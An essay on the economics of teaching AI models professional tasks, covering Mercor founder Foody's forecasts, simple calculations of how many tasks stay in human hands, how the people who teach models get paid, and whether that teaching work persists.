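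Farboodi and colleagues find that this competition for computing may leave some tasks to people for a long time. With a fixed amount of machinery, the share of tasks that people do falls as a power of time. If the share were inversely proportional to time, for instance, it would be 40% after five years, 20% after ten and 10% after 20. Fast automation in one sector can also delay it in others. If data from software work mostly improve machines at software work, that sector absorbs the computing, leaving less for the others. The slow decline in human work depends on computing staying scarce, because the model reaches full automation within a finite time when the researchers let the amount of machinery grow.

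### How many tasks stay in human hands

A short calculation shows what Foody's scenario requires. If new tasks arrive at a steady rate and machines take each one over after some average time, then

tasks in human hands = new tasks per year × average years until takeover

The same rule gives the number of people in a shop. If 60 customers arrive every hour and each stays ten minutes, there are usually ten inside. For an economy with 1,000 new kinds of task a year, an invented figure, it gives:

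| Average time until takeover | Kinds of task in human hands | New kinds a year needed to keep 5,000 in human hands |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 year | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 6 months | 500 | 10,000 |
| 3 months | 250 | 20,000 |

If machines take over each new task after three months instead of five years, new tasks have to arrive 20 times as fast for people to have the same number to do.

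Jobs could fall much faster than the number of tasks people still do, because a new kind of work usually starts with few workers. Suppose 100 new kinds of work appear each year, and each gains 1,000 workers a year until machines take it over. If machines take over after five years, each kind grows to 5,000 workers, and total employment at any time is 1.25 million. If they take over after three months, each kind reaches only 250 workers, and the total is about 3,100. Takeover that is 20 times faster cuts employment 400-fold, because people do a twentieth as many kinds of work and each kind has, on average, a twentieth as many workers.

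A few kinds of task that machines are slow to take over can offset much of this. If machines take over 90% of new tasks in three months but need ten years for the other 10%, the average is about 1.2 years. With 1,000 new kinds of task a year, people would be doing 1,225 kinds at any given time, and 1,000 of those would be slow ones. The work people do in such an economy depends mainly on which tasks are hard to teach to machines.

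If a model must learn a task from the first person to do it, the model can't take over until that person finishes. A 1,000-hour project takes one person about 25 weeks, so a model can't take over work of that length within three months unless it learns some other way. When a model has to wait for a person to finish, the speed of human work limits how soon AI can do new things, however much computing power a developer has.

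The teaching itself might not employ many people. At 500 practice tasks of ten hours each, teaching one kind of task takes 5,000 hours. If each person works 2,000 hours a year, teaching 1,000 new kinds a year would employ 2,500 people, and teaching 20,000 would employ 50,000. Foody forecasts that most high-end knowledge workers will train models, which would require far more new kinds of task. If those workers numbered ten million, they could teach four million kinds a year, over 200 times the number in the O*NET database of American occupational tasks.

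That total is plausible only if people teach similar things separately in many companies. Foody does expect many people to train models in their own full-time jobs, but then the economy isn't doing each task once. His forecasts of mass employment and one-time teaching are in tension, because the less often people have to repeat the teaching, the fewer people it employs.

### Who teaches, and who gets paid

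Foody's scenario relies on people being paid to teach models, but a model could also learn from recordings of ordinary work or from being used. The people whose skills it learns are paid very differently in each case.

| How the model learns | What people do | What they receive | Who controls the taught skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid teaching | write tasks and rubrics | an hourly rate or a fee | the developer that trains the model |
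| Paid demonstrations | record themselves doing long tasks | an hourly rate | the developer |
| Recording at work | their usual jobs | their usual wages | the employer or its software supplier, depending on contracts and law |
| Learning from use | accept, reject or correct a model's work | usually nothing extra | the model's provider or its customer, depending on their agreement |

Foody told Conversations with Tyler that Mercor can pay a poet $150 an hour because a model applies what the poet teaches across billions of users. He mentions no payment for later use. A supplier may earn more from its tasks, since it can sell them to several developers unless it has promised one of them exclusivity.

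In *AI 2027*, a forecast in the form of a story, people are paid to demonstrate skills. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) imagine that in January 2027 a fictional company, OpenBrain, pays people to record themselves solving long tasks. A note gives the sum:

20,000 full-time workers × 2,000 hours × $100 an hour = $4 billion a year

That is 40 million hours a year, about four times the rate at which Mercor's experts worked in the second quarter of 2026. But the story doesn't follow the do-it-once pattern exactly. OpenBrain also uses large amounts of model-written data and trains on video games, coding challenges and research tasks. By March 2027, only about two months after the paid recordings, its models have fully automated coding and can quickly build training environments for their own weak skills. The story doesn't mention whether the recordings stop. In November 2025 the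 writers added a note to *AI 2027* saying that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their median forecasts were somewhat later.

Recording ordinary work would avoid the cost of separate demonstrations. The Harvard Business School AI Institute points to meeting assistants such as Granola and Otter, whose transcripts capture how capable people handle a difficult client or a complex negotiation. Farboodi and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI expects models to train on recordings of professionals' daily work. When Cowen asked what a year's recordings of his conversations would be worth, Foody guessed at least tens of thousands of dollars and perhaps hundreds of thousands. He thought most people would refuse, for privacy reasons, to let a general model train on theirs.

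Such recordings would also lack the tests that paid teaching supplies, which can score a model's attempts. Foody considers these tests more valuable than material that a model can read or imitate. A recorded negotiation, for example, shows what one lawyer said but doesn't contain a rule for scoring a different approach.

Workers may also hold back what they know. In an online experiment with full-time American workers, Cullen, Li and Li (2025, *Labor as Capital*) found that participants shared less of their expertise when the researchers made them aware that workplace data could train AI to replicate it. If people behave the same way at work, recording could slow the transfer of the skills that employers most want to copy.

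Workers in the study preferred to own their data individually. In Cullen and colleagues' model, individual ownership stops workers from withholding what they know, but each worker's data weaken the bargaining position of all the others. If ten insurance adjusters know the same method and their employer needs only one of them to teach it to a model, each has reason to sell cheaply before a colleague does. Those who refuse gain little once somebody else has sold. Cullen and colleagues find that collective ownership gives the best result, since workers then share what they know and benefit from the productivity gains.

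Learning from use takes even less extra human effort, because people already judge a model's output as they use it, as programmers do when they accept or reject Cursor's suggestions. Foody expects models eventually to learn from outcomes such as pupils' test scores or completed sales, but he thinks they will still need guidance along the way, for instance about which teaching styles work best. A pupil's exam result arrives months after a lesson and depends on many other things, so it does little to show which of the model's explanations should change.

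### Work that is hard to teach once

Tax returns suit Foody's argument unusually well because they recur every year and written rules determine most of the answers. A merger between two particular companies happens only once, and the differences between mergers are a bigger obstacle than the cost of teaching. If the lawyers' part in a merger cost $500,000, a skill that cost $1 million to teach would pay for itself after two mergers, provided the second was enough like the first. Checking contracts is similar from one merger to the next, so people could teach it to a machine. Negotiations depend on who is negotiating and what each side will accept, so a lesson from one may be wrong for another.

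Foody told Cowen that in many areas of law the right approach exists only in experts' heads, and that models will struggle unless somebody puts it into training data. Poetry raises a similar problem. When Foody said that rubrics would be the most useful material for teaching it, Cowen cited the philosopher Immanuel Kant's view that a rubric cannot capture taste. Foody suggested having people with good taste choose between pairs of answers until the model learned their preferences. This can teach a skill that nobody can define, but it takes many human judgements instead of one careful explanation.

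Hundreds of examples may not be enough even when experts can write rubrics. After Mercor trained GLM 4.7 on roughly 1,800 tasks from three professions, the model still failed 73% of its attempts at new legal tasks. One expert's example may also be unrepresentative. Foody wants the poets who grade a model to disagree to some extent, because graders who fully agreed would miss unusual cases. A developer therefore has to pay several people to teach the same skill, then decide how much weight to give each person's judgment.

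Some knowledge is used repeatedly but only in one workplace, such as a laboratory's own way of preparing slides. Someone has to teach it to a model in each workplace, and again when the software or the rules change. Employees can probably do this by correcting the model as they work if it needs only a little teaching, but if it needs hundreds of scored tasks, most workplaces will find it cheaper to keep a person in the job.

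Long projects combine several of these difficulties. Foody says there is a long way to go before anyone can tell a model to spend 90 days building a start-up. Even in *AI 2027*, research judgement is hard to train because results take longer to arrive and there are fewer examples to learn from. A person who spends 90 days building a start-up gives a model only one example, and much of the start-up's success or failure may be due to luck.

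### Whether teaching work runs out

If Foody is right, work on each skill should end once models have learned it, but teaching as a whole should continue. The total amount of work does seem to have held up, judging by Mercor's own figures. Angelo (2026), in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’*, reported in January that Mercor's website claimed the company paid experts about $2 million a day, at an average of $86 an hour. That implies roughly 23,000 hours a day, or 2.1 million a quarter. Foody gave a figure of 2.5 million hours for the second quarter of 2026, about a fifth more.

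Angelo reports that individual projects last weeks or months. Katie Williams, who had spent about six months transcribing and rating videos for Mercor, joked that she was training AI to take her job someday. But a project can end for many reasons. One communications expert lost most of her hours while her project's workforce tripled, and Mercor restarted other work at lower pay after ending thousands of contracts. In both cases the customer still wanted the work, so neither case shows that a model had learned the skill.

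The fall from 100 people to 20 in Foody's project is more direct evidence, though it has all the weaknesses of his account. Another sign is that when demand in the wider market moved from crowdsourced labelling to professionals' tasks and rubrics, teaching as a whole continued, but much of it went to different people. Someone who labelled examples for a few dollars an hour could rarely switch to writing legal rubrics, and lawyers may lose this work in turn if the next tasks need engineers or surgeons.

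Suppliers could settle much of this by publishing how many hours of work customers bought for each skill and how well models performed that skill over the same period. If hours fell soon after scores rose, and the same people then found work on harder skills, that would be good evidence for both parts of Foody's scenario.

### When machines do new tasks first

The scenario assumes that people are better than machines at tasks nobody has done before. Farboodi and colleagues give a reason to expect this for now: people need far less data than machines to become competent. People would then have an advantage on each new task until their work on it produced enough data for machines to catch up.

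But the researchers also describe an economy in which a new task resembles old ones so closely that machines can do it from the start. Data from old tasks help automate new ones, which produce data that help automate the next. Which economy emerges depends on how fast new tasks appear and how well training carries over to them. Machines have time to learn similar tasks when new ones appear slowly, but when new tasks appear quickly, the tasks most like them are also recent, so machines have little relevant data and people stay useful.

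The rate at which new tasks arrive and the time until machines take them over, the two numbers in the stock calculation, are therefore linked. Faster arrival might also lengthen the time until takeover, so new tasks might not have to arrive a full 20 times as fast. Better transfer would shorten that time and could reduce it to zero for many tasks.

GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games suggest that machines may already be able to do some new tasks without a person doing them first, unless Astra had practised on similar games. Foody expects the human advantage to last much longer in professional work. He thinks models will soon automate 50% or 75% of what experts do but struggle with the rest for a very long time. He gave no measurements to support either figure.

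Even if machines did every new task first, people could still decide which tasks were worth doing. In his June essay, Foody imagines models eventually training only on goals that people set. Poetry shows why these choices don't automatically pass to whoever is most skilled. Cowen mentioned studies in which readers often preferred AI-written poems that people with trained taste considered worse. Foody said which poems to favor depends on what a developer is trying to achieve, and left the decision to the AI companies' researchers and product leaders. Even if a model could write both kinds of poem perfectly, someone would still need to choose between them. Such decisions can matter a great deal, but making them takes far fewer people than writing thousands of practice tasks.

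People might also keep the job of checking machines' work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that automation takes away the high pay of any job whose results can be measured, and that society should treat the training of human checkers as a public good (quoted in Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter, *Import AI 447*; Clark, 2026).

Checkers need experience, which people usually gain by doing the work. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) presents a model in which experts hand older tasks to machines and give novices the new ones. If machines took over each new task after three months, a novice who needed two years of practice would never get that much. If machines did new tasks first, novices would have none to practise on, and the next generation of checkers would have to learn another way.
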